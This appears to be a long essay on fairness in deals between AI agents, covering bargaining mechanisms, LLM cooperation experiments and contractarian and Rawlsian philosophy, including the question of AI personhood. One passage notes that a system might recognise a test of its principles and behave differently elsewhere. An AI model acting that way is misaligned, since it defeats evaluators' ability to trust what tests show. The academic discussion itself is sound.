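Cognizant's arbiter, which sets the price halfway between the two stated limits, fails on truthfulness. Suppose each true limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from $900 to $1,000. In the best-known equilibrium of the midpoint rule, buyers understate their limits and sellers overstate theirs, and a sale happens only if the buyer's true limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A buyer who would pay $960 reports about $948, a seller who would accept $940 reports about $952, and they miss a sale that would have given them a combined gain of $20. Over many such encounters,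 the parties obtain about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this case no other rule does better on average while satisfying the last three conditions.

A platform could instead charge the buyer the seller's stated limit and pay the seller the buyer's. Both would then do best by stating their true limits. For the holiday package, however, the buyer would pay $910 and the seller would receive $1,000, so the platform would have to cover the $90 difference, which equals the whole gain from the sale. A price fixed in advance needs no subsidy and gives no reason to lie, but it loses every sale in which both limits are above the price or both are below it. Designers therefore have to choose whether to give up truthful limits, pay a subsidy or lose some sales that would benefit both sides.

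The theorem assumes that limits are private. If agents could prove what their users had told them, as with the signed documents that Anthropic has considered, an arbiter could check the limits they report. But users who expected this could give their own agents false limits, in which case the users would be lying instead of the agents.

### Auctions from equal budgets

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells. The auction ends when everything has sold and nobody would prefer another survivor's purchases to their own, a condition Dworkin called the envy test. Because the survivors start with equal buying power, the differences in what they end up with come from their preferences.

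The same method works for the computing cluster. If A and B each have 100 tokens, the market clears when all the compute costs 120 tokens and all the bandwidth costs 80. A gets more value per token from compute, so it spends all its tokens on compute and receives 83.3% of it. B gets equal value per token from both goods, and buys all the bandwidth and the remaining compute. A ends with 66.7 points and B with 50. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's share with its own tokens. When valuations are additive, as they are here, the equal-budget division also maximises the product of the agents' values, so it is Nash's solution with a disagreement point where both agents get nothing.

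| Rule, with truthful agents | A's share of the compute | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divides, B chooses | 62.5% | 50 | 62.5 |
| Adjusted winner | 71.4% | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Equal budgets | 83.3% | 66.7 | 50 |

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes an auction of this kind for AI agents, to address the problem that some users have more capable agents than others. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would bid for a shared pool of resources and opportunities. No user should end up preferring another's resources and unspent currency to their own.

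Giving agents equal currency would stop rich users from outbidding everyone else, but it would not make the agents equally good at spending it. It might not have closed the gap between the strong and weak models in Anthropic's trial markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* allows the envy test to apply to either users or their agents. The choice matters because a weak agent that misunderstands its user might report no envy after buying the wrong things.

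When there are few bidders, they can also manipulate the prices. B could raise its result from 50 to 62 points by claiming to value compute at 79 and bandwidth at 21. In a market with thousands of agents, a single false report would hardly move prices, so the method is safer on a large platform, provided that nobody can collect several budgets by registering several identities. The method also suits goods that nobody owns, like the resources on Dworkin's island, better than goods that already have an owner, like a hotel's rooms. A platform's spare computing capacity is similar to the island's resources in this respect.

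### Mechanisms tested on language models

The broadest evidence on how rules affect trained agents comes from Tewolde and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model, all from 2024 and 2025, was told to maximise its own points. The models played one another in every combination and made over 50,000 decisions.

There were three games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally among them. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other.

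In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation: the partner's record | 0.321 | not tested |
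| Reputation: also the records of earlier partners | 0.227 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The size of these differences is surprising because Tewolde and colleagues also prove that the mechanisms are equally capable in theory. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can sustain that outcome in equilibrium, though repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also needs the fuller records. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier for models to understand because they state the changed incentives openly, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's record. He also cautions that the study compares particular versions of each mechanism. The models had no agreed norm for reading the records, which a community might have supplied.

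The theorem gives no reason to choose a fairer outcome over a less fair one. In the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, each agent prefers both (4, 1) and (2, 2) to the equilibrium in which they randomise, so the mechanisms can sustain either outcome. Tewolde and colleagues note that some contracts in earlier research excluded inefficient outcomes but left welfare unequally distributed.

The models' own results under contracts were also uneven. Average scores ran from 0.450 for GPT-4o to 1.138 for Gemini without reasoning, and a model can score above 1 only if others get less than they would under full cooperation. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's figure varied widely over the three repetitions, so a few bad contracts may explain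 it, and the gap narrowed after selection. The models almost never gave reducing inequality as a reason for their decisions, which is unsurprising given their instructions. The experiment partly supports the view that fairness belongs in the rules. Good rules led agents with no concern for fairness to cooperate, but did not produce equal gains.

In practice, agents also negotiate in words. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents delegate to and negotiate with each other, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that neither protocol ensures that a negotiation is efficient or hard to manipulate. They wrote message formats for alternating offers and sealed bids, and added a program that checks each message before delivery and blocks any that break the rules, such as one that discloses a bid too early.

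In the bargaining test, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other has the reverse values. Splitting each good equally is envy-free and gives each agent 150 points, or 75% of the possible total, but each could have 200 by taking the good it prefers. When the two Llama models haggled without a set format and reached a deal, they obtained 75% and 76% of the possible total. The formats raised this to 76% and 84%, and adding the checker gave 78% and 83%. In a further test, three agents had to divide five tasks without envy and reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts.

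### Rules that aim at equal benefit

If a mechanism produces equality only when equality is one of its objectives, designers can add that objective. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) trained a coordinator to pursue equality. The coordinator offers two agents a share of what they earn and keeps the rest. The agents differ in skill, which the coordinator can't observe, and it must offer both the same share. But it can change the share from moment to moment, so it can offer more while the poorer agent is earning.

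During training, the coordinator's objective is its own income minus a penalty for unequal wealth among the three parties. The income term is necessary because wealth is also perfectly equal when nobody earns anything. Tłuczek and colleagues compared this coordinator with a fixed two-thirds share for the agents in the Coin Game, where agents collect coloured coins on a grid. Total wealth was 45.5 under both arrangements. With the coordinator, equality, measured so that 1 means identical wealth, rose from 0.947 to 0.992, and the poorest party's wealth rose from 11.2 to 14.7. When the coordinator was trained only to maximise its own income, total wealth fell to 3.4.

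The results were weaker in a more complex game where agents gather materials, trade and build houses. Equality was about the same as with the fixed share, between 0.88 and 0.92 depending on the size of the penalty. One version reached a much higher total, but its results varied greatly between training runs. The evidence that equality doesn't lower the total therefore comes mainly from one small game.

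Data and trained models raise a different problem, because agents can copy them. The Shapley value divides a fixed sum, but if several hospitals train a model together, every one of them can have the whole model. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, propose that each member's reward should depend on how much it benefits the others. Their Balanced Reciprocity Axiom requires every two members to gain equally from each other's participation. If Rᵢ(C) is member i's reward in group C,

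Rᵢ(C) − Rᵢ(C without j) = Rⱼ(C) − Rⱼ(C without i).

They also require that at least one member gets the full value of the group's work, and that each agent outside the group gets what it could achieve alone. These three conditions determine every reward.

Suppose that the datasets of agents 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, and that the values add up when the agents combine them. When agents 1 and 2 cooperate, agent 2 gets the full value of 3, a gain of 1. The axiom requires agent 1 to gain 1 too, so it gets 2. The same calculation gives agents 1 and 3 rewards of 2 and 4, and agents 2 and 3 rewards of 4 and 5. When all three cooperate, agent 3 gets 6. It would have had 5 without agent 1, so it gains 1 from agent 1. Agent 1 must also gain 1 from agent 3, and it would have had 2 without agent 3, so it gets 3. By the same reasoning, agent 2 gets 5. A rescaled Shapley value from earlier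 research gives 2, 4 and 6, which breaks the axiom because agent 3 gains 1 from agent 1 but agent 1 gains only 0.5 from agent 3.

Filter and colleagues argue that balanced gains prevent one member from extracting concessions by threatening to leave. But balancing gains is wasteful, because Agent 1 gets a model worth 3 when it could be given a copy of the one worth 6 for free. That may be a reasonable way to reward contributions, but it is hard to defend to a hospital whose patients would benefit from the better model. Gains can also be balanced when two members harm each other equally. In a four-member example, two members with interchangeable data each get 5, though either would get 7 if the other stayed away. Comparing gains also requires a common measure, such as a model's accuracy, which agents with different uses for the model may not accept.

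### Who chooses the rules?

Someone still has to choose and enforce the rules, and the choice matters even among reasonable ones. Equal budgets give A 66.7 points, while divide-and-choose gives it 50 if it has to divide. Both results are envy-free, so whoever picks the rule largely determines the division. A platform owner may also prefer rules that favour itself, like the coordinator that cared only about its income.

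Agents can choose the rules themselves, and Tewolde and colleagues let them do so. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, then marked every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, and a winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. In most of the games, at least one proposal had everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Agents with opposed interests can evidently agree on rules without a designer who knows what they want.

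But an agent may approve a rule merely because it is better than having none. Suppose again that the payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky are money, and that the agents vote on how much Agent 1 should pay Agent 2 when both play B. Agent 1 proposes 1.1 and Agent 2 proposes 1.9. If each approves only its own proposal, the draw breaks the tie, and each gets 2.5 on average. That seems fair, but only because of the tie-breaking rule. The experimenters chose that rule and supplied the software that enforced the contracts. Developers who don't trust one another would need to agree on both before their agents could vote.

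This is still better than leaving everything to the platform. Developers may find it easier to agree on a voting rule than on a price, especially if their agents will be buyers in some deals and sellers in others. Requiring everyone's consent also protects each agent from a contract that would leave it worse off than having no contract, though it lets a single agent hold out for better terms.

A vote does not protect people who have no part in it. In the traveller's dilemma, the sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, and a contract that both sellers approve may be bad for their customers. Tewolde therefore argues that future tests should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

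## Fairness as mutual advantage between self-interested agents

A platform can enforce rules on the agents that use it, but many agents will meet where nobody enforces anything. On the contractarian view, these agents can still have reason to treat each other fairly, even without affection or shared loyalty, because each gains by accepting fair terms.

This view draws on the philosopher David Hume's *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), which argues that rules of justice have force because they are useful. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them, whoever owned it before. If nature gave everyone all they wanted, nobody would need property. Justice is useful between these extremes, when goods are limited and people can produce more together than apart. The political philosopher John Rawls later called these conditions the circumstances of justice. Hume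 also explained how justice could extend to strangers. A family adopts the rules it needs to live together, and a society of several families extends them to all its members. When separate societies start dealing with each other for "mutual convenience and advantage", the rules extend to those dealings too, whether or not the two peoples like each other.

However, an agent may still gain by breaking a rule that benefits everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this, so each works alone and both lose their harvests.

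### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that self-interested agents can escape this problem without a court or a sovereign. His theory consists of a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, an argument for keeping to that division, and a restriction on the starting position for bargaining.

Gauthier called the rule minimax relative concession. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up, and the rule selects the agreement that minimizes the largest such concession. For two parties, this gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so in the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky the rule again selects the coin flip between B and S. Each agent then concedes a quarter of its greatest possible gain, while B or S alone would make one agent concede half.

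The rule is meant for bargainers who see no reason to concede a larger fraction than the others do. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) objects in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that this assumes all the parties need one another about equally. A buyer with two competing sellers can do without either one, so the buyer has no self-interested reason to match a seller's concession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining in 2013, though his revised principle still maximizes the smallest proportionate gain.

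Gauthier distinguished two dispositions to explain why anyone would keep to the division. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps to fair terms with partners it expects to do the same, and otherwise does what is best for itself. Constrained maximisers refuse to cooperate with any agent they recognise as a straightforward maximiser, so that agent misses the gains from cooperation.

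Whether constraint benefits an agent therefore depends on how well agents recognise each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, with the payoffs divided by three, an agent gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The share of constrained maximisers in the population is r. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, with probability q it mistakes its partner for a cooperator and cooperates while the partner defects. In all other cases both defect.

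A constrained maximiser can expect

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3,

because mutual cooperation is worth 1/3 more than mutual defection, and cooperating alone is worth 1/3 less. A straightforward maximiser can expect

1/3 + 2rq/3,

because exploiting a cooperator is worth 2/3 more than mutual defection. Constraint pays better if rp > (1 + r)q, which is the same as

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

Suppose that constrained agents recognise each other with probability p = 0.8 and are exploited by straightforward agents with probability q = 0.2, so p/q is 4. If half the population is constrained, constrained agents do better than straightforward ones when p/q exceeds 3. Here their average payoff is 0.433, against 0.400 for straightforward agents. If only a quarter is constrained, p/q has to exceed 5, so constrained agents do worse, averaging 0.350 against 0.367.

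The break-even share in this example is one third. Developers have reason to build more constrained agents when the share is above that and fewer when it is below. As Uzan-Milofsky notes, the fewer constrained maximisers there are, the better they must be at recognising each other. If they make up a tenth of the population, p must be more than eleven times q. Gauthier's argument is therefore better at explaining how cooperation lasts than how it starts.

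Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation to allow for constrained agents that exploit each other by accident, and still found the argument defective. He suggests that the argument may apply only to a single newcomer in a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can treat r as fixed. This objection is less damaging for software than for people, because a developer that releases an agent into a market of already trained agents is roughly in the newcomer's position, at least until its competitors retrain theirs.

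Constrained maximisation is harder in larger groups. A constrained maximiser should cooperate with cooperators and defect against everyone else, but often it can't do both at once. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of an athlete who suspects one rival of taking steroids. The athlete can't take steroids against that rival and compete cleanly against the others. In the three-player public goods game, an agent likewise can't contribute for one partner's benefit and withhold from the other.

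Philosophers have also doubted whether acting on a constrained maximiser's disposition is rational, even if having that disposition is profitable. Once a partner has committed to cooperating, an agent that cares only about its own payoff would still do better by defecting.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Gauthier thought of people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty. Software's dispositions could be much easier to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma suggests that conditional strategies make more sense for someone designing an agent than for someone playing the game. A player can form an intention and later drop it, but a designer can write the condition into a program that has no way to reconsider. This largely answers the doubt about the moment of action, because the designer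 makes the rational choice and the program only carries it out.

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built agents on this principle and entered them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they did better than amoral competitors. The agents are programs that can read and run one another. His version of a constrained maximiser cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. But running a partner's program to predict its move can fail. If one program does the same as its partner and the other does the opposite, each may keep running the other without ever choosing a move.

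Another of Danielson's successful programs, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with a partner that would otherwise defect, so it exploits agents that cooperate unconditionally. A self-interested designer may well prefer this program, since being fair to an agent that never retaliates brings no benefit.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided the problem of endless loops by letting programs compare texts. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. One program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2/3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, where the language models that Tewolde and colleagues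 tested always defected. In Gauthier's condition, p is 1 and q is 0, so constraint is advantageous however rare it is.

Present-day agents fall well short of this. Two developers would have to submit identical text or agree on a looser test. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them how it will negotiate. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep the weights secret, and an operator could show one program and run another. Both sides could more easily inspect a short program that limits what each model may agree to, if someone they trust confirms that this is the program running. If only one side can read the other, the result may be worse than if neither can, because the readable agent is easy to exploit.

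Even perfect recognition doesn't determine how agents divide the gains from cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile partner. Suppose, in the original units of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that both players submit a program under which Agent 2 always cooperates and Agent 1 defects 40% of the time, but which always defects if the two programs' texts differ. Agent 1 averages 2.4 and Agent 2 averages 1.2. Agent 2 does badly, but it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

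Gauthier replies that agents should be *narrowly* compliant, cooperating only on terms that are nearly fair and efficient. A broadly compliant agent, which accepts anything better than no cooperation, invites offers like this one. The advice is sensible for an agent whose partners know in advance that it will refuse such offers. If a partner finds out too late, both lose the gains from cooperation.

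### Threats and the starting point of bargaining

In the earlier example, two agents divide 10 units of computing time, and Nash's solution from (0, 0) is (5, 5). Suppose that, unless they agree, Agent 1 will flood Agent 2's other services with junk requests, which would lower Agent 2's payoff by the equivalent of 4 units and leave Agent 1's unchanged. The disagreement point is then (0, −4). If x is Agent 1's share, Nash's product is x(14 − x), which peaks at x = 7, so the division becomes (7, 3). Agent 1 would also gain from the threat under minimax relative concession, though less, with a division of about (5.8, 4.2).

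Gauthier blocks such threats with the Lockean proviso, a restriction adapted from John Locke's theory of property. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that the proviso forbids "worsening the situation of others" unless this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. It does not require anyone to make others better off. A party's situation is worsened if it is worse than it would have been in the other's absence. The junk requests would worsen Agent 2's situation in this sense, and Agent 1 does not need them to avoid worsening its own. Bargaining therefore starts from (0, 0) and ends at (5, 5). A hotel that turns down a low offer only fails to benefit the traveller, so it may threaten to refuse in order to get a better price.

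Some cases are harder to classify. If Agent 1's own work slows Agent 2's services, the proviso may allow the work to continue, since stopping would make Agent 1 worse off. But Agent 2 may be unable to tell genuine work from work that Agent 1 invented to apply pressure.

Other theorists, including Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, take threats as given. Their *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) introduced the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, for two agents who can make binding agreements and pay each other in a common currency. If an outcome pays them a and b, its cooperative part is (a + b)/2 for each. Its competitive part is (a − b)/2 for Agent 1 and the negative of that for Agent 2. The coco value gives each agent the highest cooperative part available. It then adds to Agent 1's payoff the largest competitive part that Agent 1 can guarantee against a hostile Agent 2,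 and subtracts the same amount from Agent 2's.

In the computing example, the highest cooperative part is 5. Agent 1 can guarantee a competitive part of (0 + 4)/2 = 2 by sending the junk requests, so the coco value is (7, 3). In Bach or Stravinsky with money payoffs, the highest cooperative part is 2.5, when both play B. Agent 2 can hold the competitive part to zero by playing S, so the coco value is (2.5, 2.5), and Agent 1 should pay 1.5 to Agent 2 when both play B. A contract could have specified any payment between 1 and 2, whereas the coco value determines a single payment.

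The coco value has practical advantages over the proviso. A program can calculate it quickly from the table of payoffs, and nobody has to decide how an agent would have fared if its partner had never existed. An agent that can do damage may also refuse terms that ignore this ability. But one of the axioms behind the coco value is that a player never loses by gaining an extra action, which is a problem when the action is a means of harming someone. The value is also hard to extend to markets with many agents. Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that, for more than two players, the axioms contradict one another when combined with a mild condition about players who make no difference to the game.

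Rewarding threats also encourages agents to acquire them. Suppose either agent can give up 1 unit to get the means to send junk requests. If only one does, it ends up with 7 − 1 = 6 and the other with 3. If both do, the disagreement point is (−4, −4), the threats cancel out, and each is left with 5 − 1 = 4. Each agent does better by getting the means to threaten, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so two self-interested agents have good reason to agree beforehand that threats will not count.

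This argument for the proviso seems stronger than Gauthier's own, which is that people won't reliably keep agreements that rest on coercion. Agent 2 has good reason to keep to (7, 3) as long as the threat remains. But the arms race gives agents a reason for restraint only if both could arm themselves. If only Agent 1 can, it gets 6 by arming and 5 by abstaining, so it has no reason to accept the proviso. Agent 2 could commit itself to rejecting any deal that rewards a threat, but Agent 1 may have committed itself first.

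The choice of bargaining formula can greatly change what each side gets. In a well-known example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, a pianist and a trumpeter are neighbors who have to divide up the time for playing. The trumpeter would rather have both play at once than neither, while the pianist would rather have silence, so the trumpeter has the stronger threat. Uzan-Milofsky reports that the trumpeter would get 93% of the playing time under Nash's formula and 56% under Gauthier's.

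The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism sets out the dilemma this creates for contractarians. If they impose a fair starting point on agents that would not choose it, they rely on a moral norm that doesn't come from the agreement. If they don't impose one, the result may be what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". Self-interest can supply most of what the proviso requires when agents have roughly equal power, but the proviso needs another basis when their power is very unequal.

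### Parties with nothing to offer

Hume described the most extreme inequality by imagining rational creatures who live among human beings but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but people would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. He thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans, whom he considered far superior to Indians, had imagined themselves in the same relation to them and had thrown off even the restraints of humanity. So the strong can be badly wrong about who falls outside justice, and they stand to gain from the mistake.

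Many philosophers regard this implication as a decisive objection to contractarianism. If someone adds nothing to the gains from cooperation and can't harm the others, self-interested agents have no reason to share with them, however much they need or suffer. The proviso doesn't help them either, because Gauthier defends it as a condition of cooperating with someone, and the strong may have no wish to cooperate with the powerless. Among AI agents, the excluded are often bystanders, such as the customers in the traveller's dilemma, who pay for the sellers' cooperation.

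Contractarians have tried to show that mutual advantage includes more people than it seems to. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that many disabled people who appear unable to contribute could do so with suitable support, so others gain by providing it. For the rest, he proposed a form of social insurance, which benefits everyone because anyone may become disabled. But people who are confident of their health will want to pay less than people who are already ill. A similar scheme might appeal to AI developers. A company whose agents win most of their negotiations this year may have the weaker model next year, so it has some reason to support minimum terms for weak agents, though this gives it no reason to protect people who have no agent.

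Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, also writing in 2005, argued that vulnerable people contribute by trusting others, which creates a climate in which everyone can rely less on enforcement. This is an attractive account of relations between people and those who care for them, but it applies poorly to a market of software agents, because Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits agents that trust everyone.

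Andrew Cohen's proposal relies on the strong caring about the weak. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog has moral standing of its own. If Jane agrees, she has a duty to the dog as well as to Bob. Large customers could likewise protect small ones by refusing to deal with any agent that cheats them. This is probably the most practical of the three proposals for AI agents, because a refusal to deal is easy to program. However, as Julia Tanner pointed out in 2013, the protection depends on what the powerful happen to care about, and they may drop it when it becomes burdensome.

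### Binmore's alternative

The economist Ken Binmore, in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), keeps Gauthier's self-interested agents but rejects constrained maximisation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so in Binmore's view the problem Gauthier set out to solve has no solution. A workable social contract has to be an equilibrium of the repeated dealings of ordinary life. People then keep to it because breaking it would leave them worse off later, and nobody needs a disposition to act against their own interest. Tennenholtz's programs also meet this requirement, because cooperating is in each player's interest once the programs can read each other.

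Repeated games have many equilibria, some much more equal than others. Binmore argues that norms of fairness evolved because they let people settle on one equilibrium without a fight. One such norm is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know which position they would occupy. To answer, people must compare how much a gain matters in each position. Binmore holds that the standard for this comparison comes from their culture, which has adjusted it over time to the balance of power.

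Binmore's account fits human societies better than Gauthier's, since it doesn't require anyone to accept more constraint than their interests allow. But it is less useful for strangers. Two agents that will meet only once have no repeated dealings to sustain a contract, and agents from rival developers have no common history to give them a shared standard of comparison. They may have picked up similar standards from human writing, but those standards reflect the balance of power among people. The account also does no more than Gauthier's for Hume's weaker creatures, because an arrangement can be an equilibrium without the consent of anyone who is unable to upset it.

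## Fairness as terms that every party could accept

Contractualists think terms are fair if each party could justify them to every other party, however weak that party is. They therefore disagree with Hume, who held that creatures too weak to help or harm anyone have no claim to justice.

Rawls gave the best-known version of this view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society's main institutions if they didn't know their own place in that society. He called this imagined situation the original position, and the lack of knowledge a veil of ignorance. People behind the veil can't favour the rich or the talented, since they may turn out to be neither. Rawls argued that they would first choose equal basic liberties. They would then allow inequalities only if everyone had a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities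 benefited the worst off the most.

Rawls didn't intend this method for single deals, but the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky shows how it works. Suppose neither party knows whether it will be Agent 1 or Agent 2. A party that considers both equally likely and wants the highest average payoff prefers B, which is worth 2.5 on average, to the coin at 2.25 and S at 2. Rawls thought that people choosing principles for their whole lives shouldn't gamble like this, and should make the worst position as good as possible. This rule, maximin, favours S, where nobody gets less than 2. The veil therefore doesn't settle the earlier disagreement between impartial standards.

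As before, multiplying Agent 2's utilities by four would reverse both results. Rawls avoided this problem by counting primary goods instead of utility. Primary goods help people pursue almost any aim, and include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Two agents' incomes can be compared in dollars, even though their satisfaction may have no common scale. Counting primary goods also gives some weight to the small inn's need, which scale-invariant bargaining solutions ignore, because an inn with little income is worse off by this measure.

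The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test that doesn't use the veil. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. To apply the test, we compare the burden that a principle places on each person with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. Only individuals' own reasons count, so nobody can defend B on the grounds that its total is 5 and S's is only 4.

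Agent 1 can object that it gets 2 less under S than under B, and Agent 2 can object that it gets 1 less under B than under S and that B leaves it with the least. Which objection is stronger depends on what the payoffs represent. If B is a delivery schedule that makes Agent 2's drivers work every night, while S only reduces Agent 1's profits, the drivers could reasonably reject a rule that always selects B. If both schedules affect only profits, alternating between them may be the only arrangement that neither side could reasonably reject.

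### Justification and bargaining strength

If both agents get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution to this game is the coin, with payoffs of (3, 1.5). Suppose that Agent 1 threatens to disrupt Agent 2's other work if they don't reach an agreement, which would lower Agent 2's payoff by 1. The disagreement point becomes (0, −1), and Nash's solution moves to B. Suppose instead that Agent 1 makes no threat, but Agent 2 has promised the work to a client and will owe a penalty of 1 if talks fail. The disagreement point is again (0, −1), so Nash's solution is again B.

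A contractualist would ask what Agent 1 could say in defence of B. If Agent 1 relied on the threat, it could say only that it would otherwise do damage, which gives Agent 2 no reason to consider the terms fair. Rawls expressed this idea in his criterion of reciprocity, which *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) uses to test terms between people and AI systems. The criterion requires those who propose terms to think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens, and not because they are dominated, manipulated or in an inferior position.

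Gauthier's proviso would also rule out the threat, but it would let Agent 1 take advantage of the penalty, which Agent 1 did not create. Contractualists have grounds to object to this too. Agent 1 would be demanding more only because Agent 2 has too much to lose by refusing.

Other bargaining advantages are easier to justify. If Agent 1 could earn 3 with another partner, S would leave it worse off than walking away, and Agent 2 has to recognise that as a good reason to reject S. Nash's solution would again be B, whereas a contractualist could defend many divisions between the coin and B. The contractualist view distinguishes three cases that Nash's formula treats alike, but it doesn't always select one division, which is a serious drawback for a booking platform that needs a single price.

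### Who can be a party?

Rawls's account of the circumstances of justice is fuller than Hume's. Cooperation must be both possible and necessary, which requires that:

- many individuals live at the same time in the same territory;
- their physical and mental powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest;
- everyone is vulnerable to attack, and to having their plans blocked by others acting together;
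- resources are moderately scarce, so that cooperation is worthwhile but not hopeless.

Trade between today's AI agents only partly meets these conditions. Computing time and hotel rooms are scarce. It is more doubtful that the agents have similar power, given the gap between strong and weak models in Anthropic's trial markets. The vulnerable parties are mainly the people whose money is at stake.

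Rawls also held that a party needs two capacities, which he called the two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair principles, apply them and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worthwhile. A party without a sense of justice would take whatever it could get, like the bargainers in Rubinstein's model, while one that had only a sense of justice would keep to fair terms but have no aims of its own. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that anyone with both powers to a minimum degree is a full and equal member of society in matters of justice.

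### The argument of *Artificial Persons*

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system with no experiences could have both moral powers, and would then be a person with claims of justice. Most philosophers who ask whether AI systems matter morally look instead for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

Understanding and applying principles are cognitive tasks that do not obviously require feeling. It is harder to show that a system without feelings could act *from* principles and not merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls drew this distinction to exclude citizens who comply only while it suits them. In their view, he needed citizens to be disposed to keep fair terms even when breaking them would benefit them, and a system could have this disposition without feeling anything. Researchers could test whether a system applies the same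 principles when it is in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that a system might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere.

They also suggest, less convincingly, that software which monitors an agent and blocks unfair proposals could play the part that motives play in people. But an agent that kept trying to cheat and failed only because a monitor stopped it would hardly have a sense of justice. Training that changes what the agent proposes is a better candidate for that role.

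Rawls would accept an artist's devotion to their work as a conception of the good, even if the artist did not care about happiness. A system might similarly devote itself to research and revise that aim over time. Critics may object that nothing can go well or badly for something that feels nothing, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that this assumes a disputed theory of welfare. Rawls did not weigh citizens' claims by the strength of their feelings, and income, computing time and freedom from interference would help a system pursue research whether or not it enjoyed the work. Critics may also object that the system's aims come from its training, but people's aims come partly from their upbringing, and people count as autonomous because they can revise those aims.

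Someone could still add sentience to Rawls's requirements. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask us to imagine non-sentient systems that work alongside people, follow the principles of justice and help to produce a surplus. When it is shared, the people tell the systems they will get nothing because they have no feelings. The systems have done everything cooperation required, and no argument they offered could change the answer.

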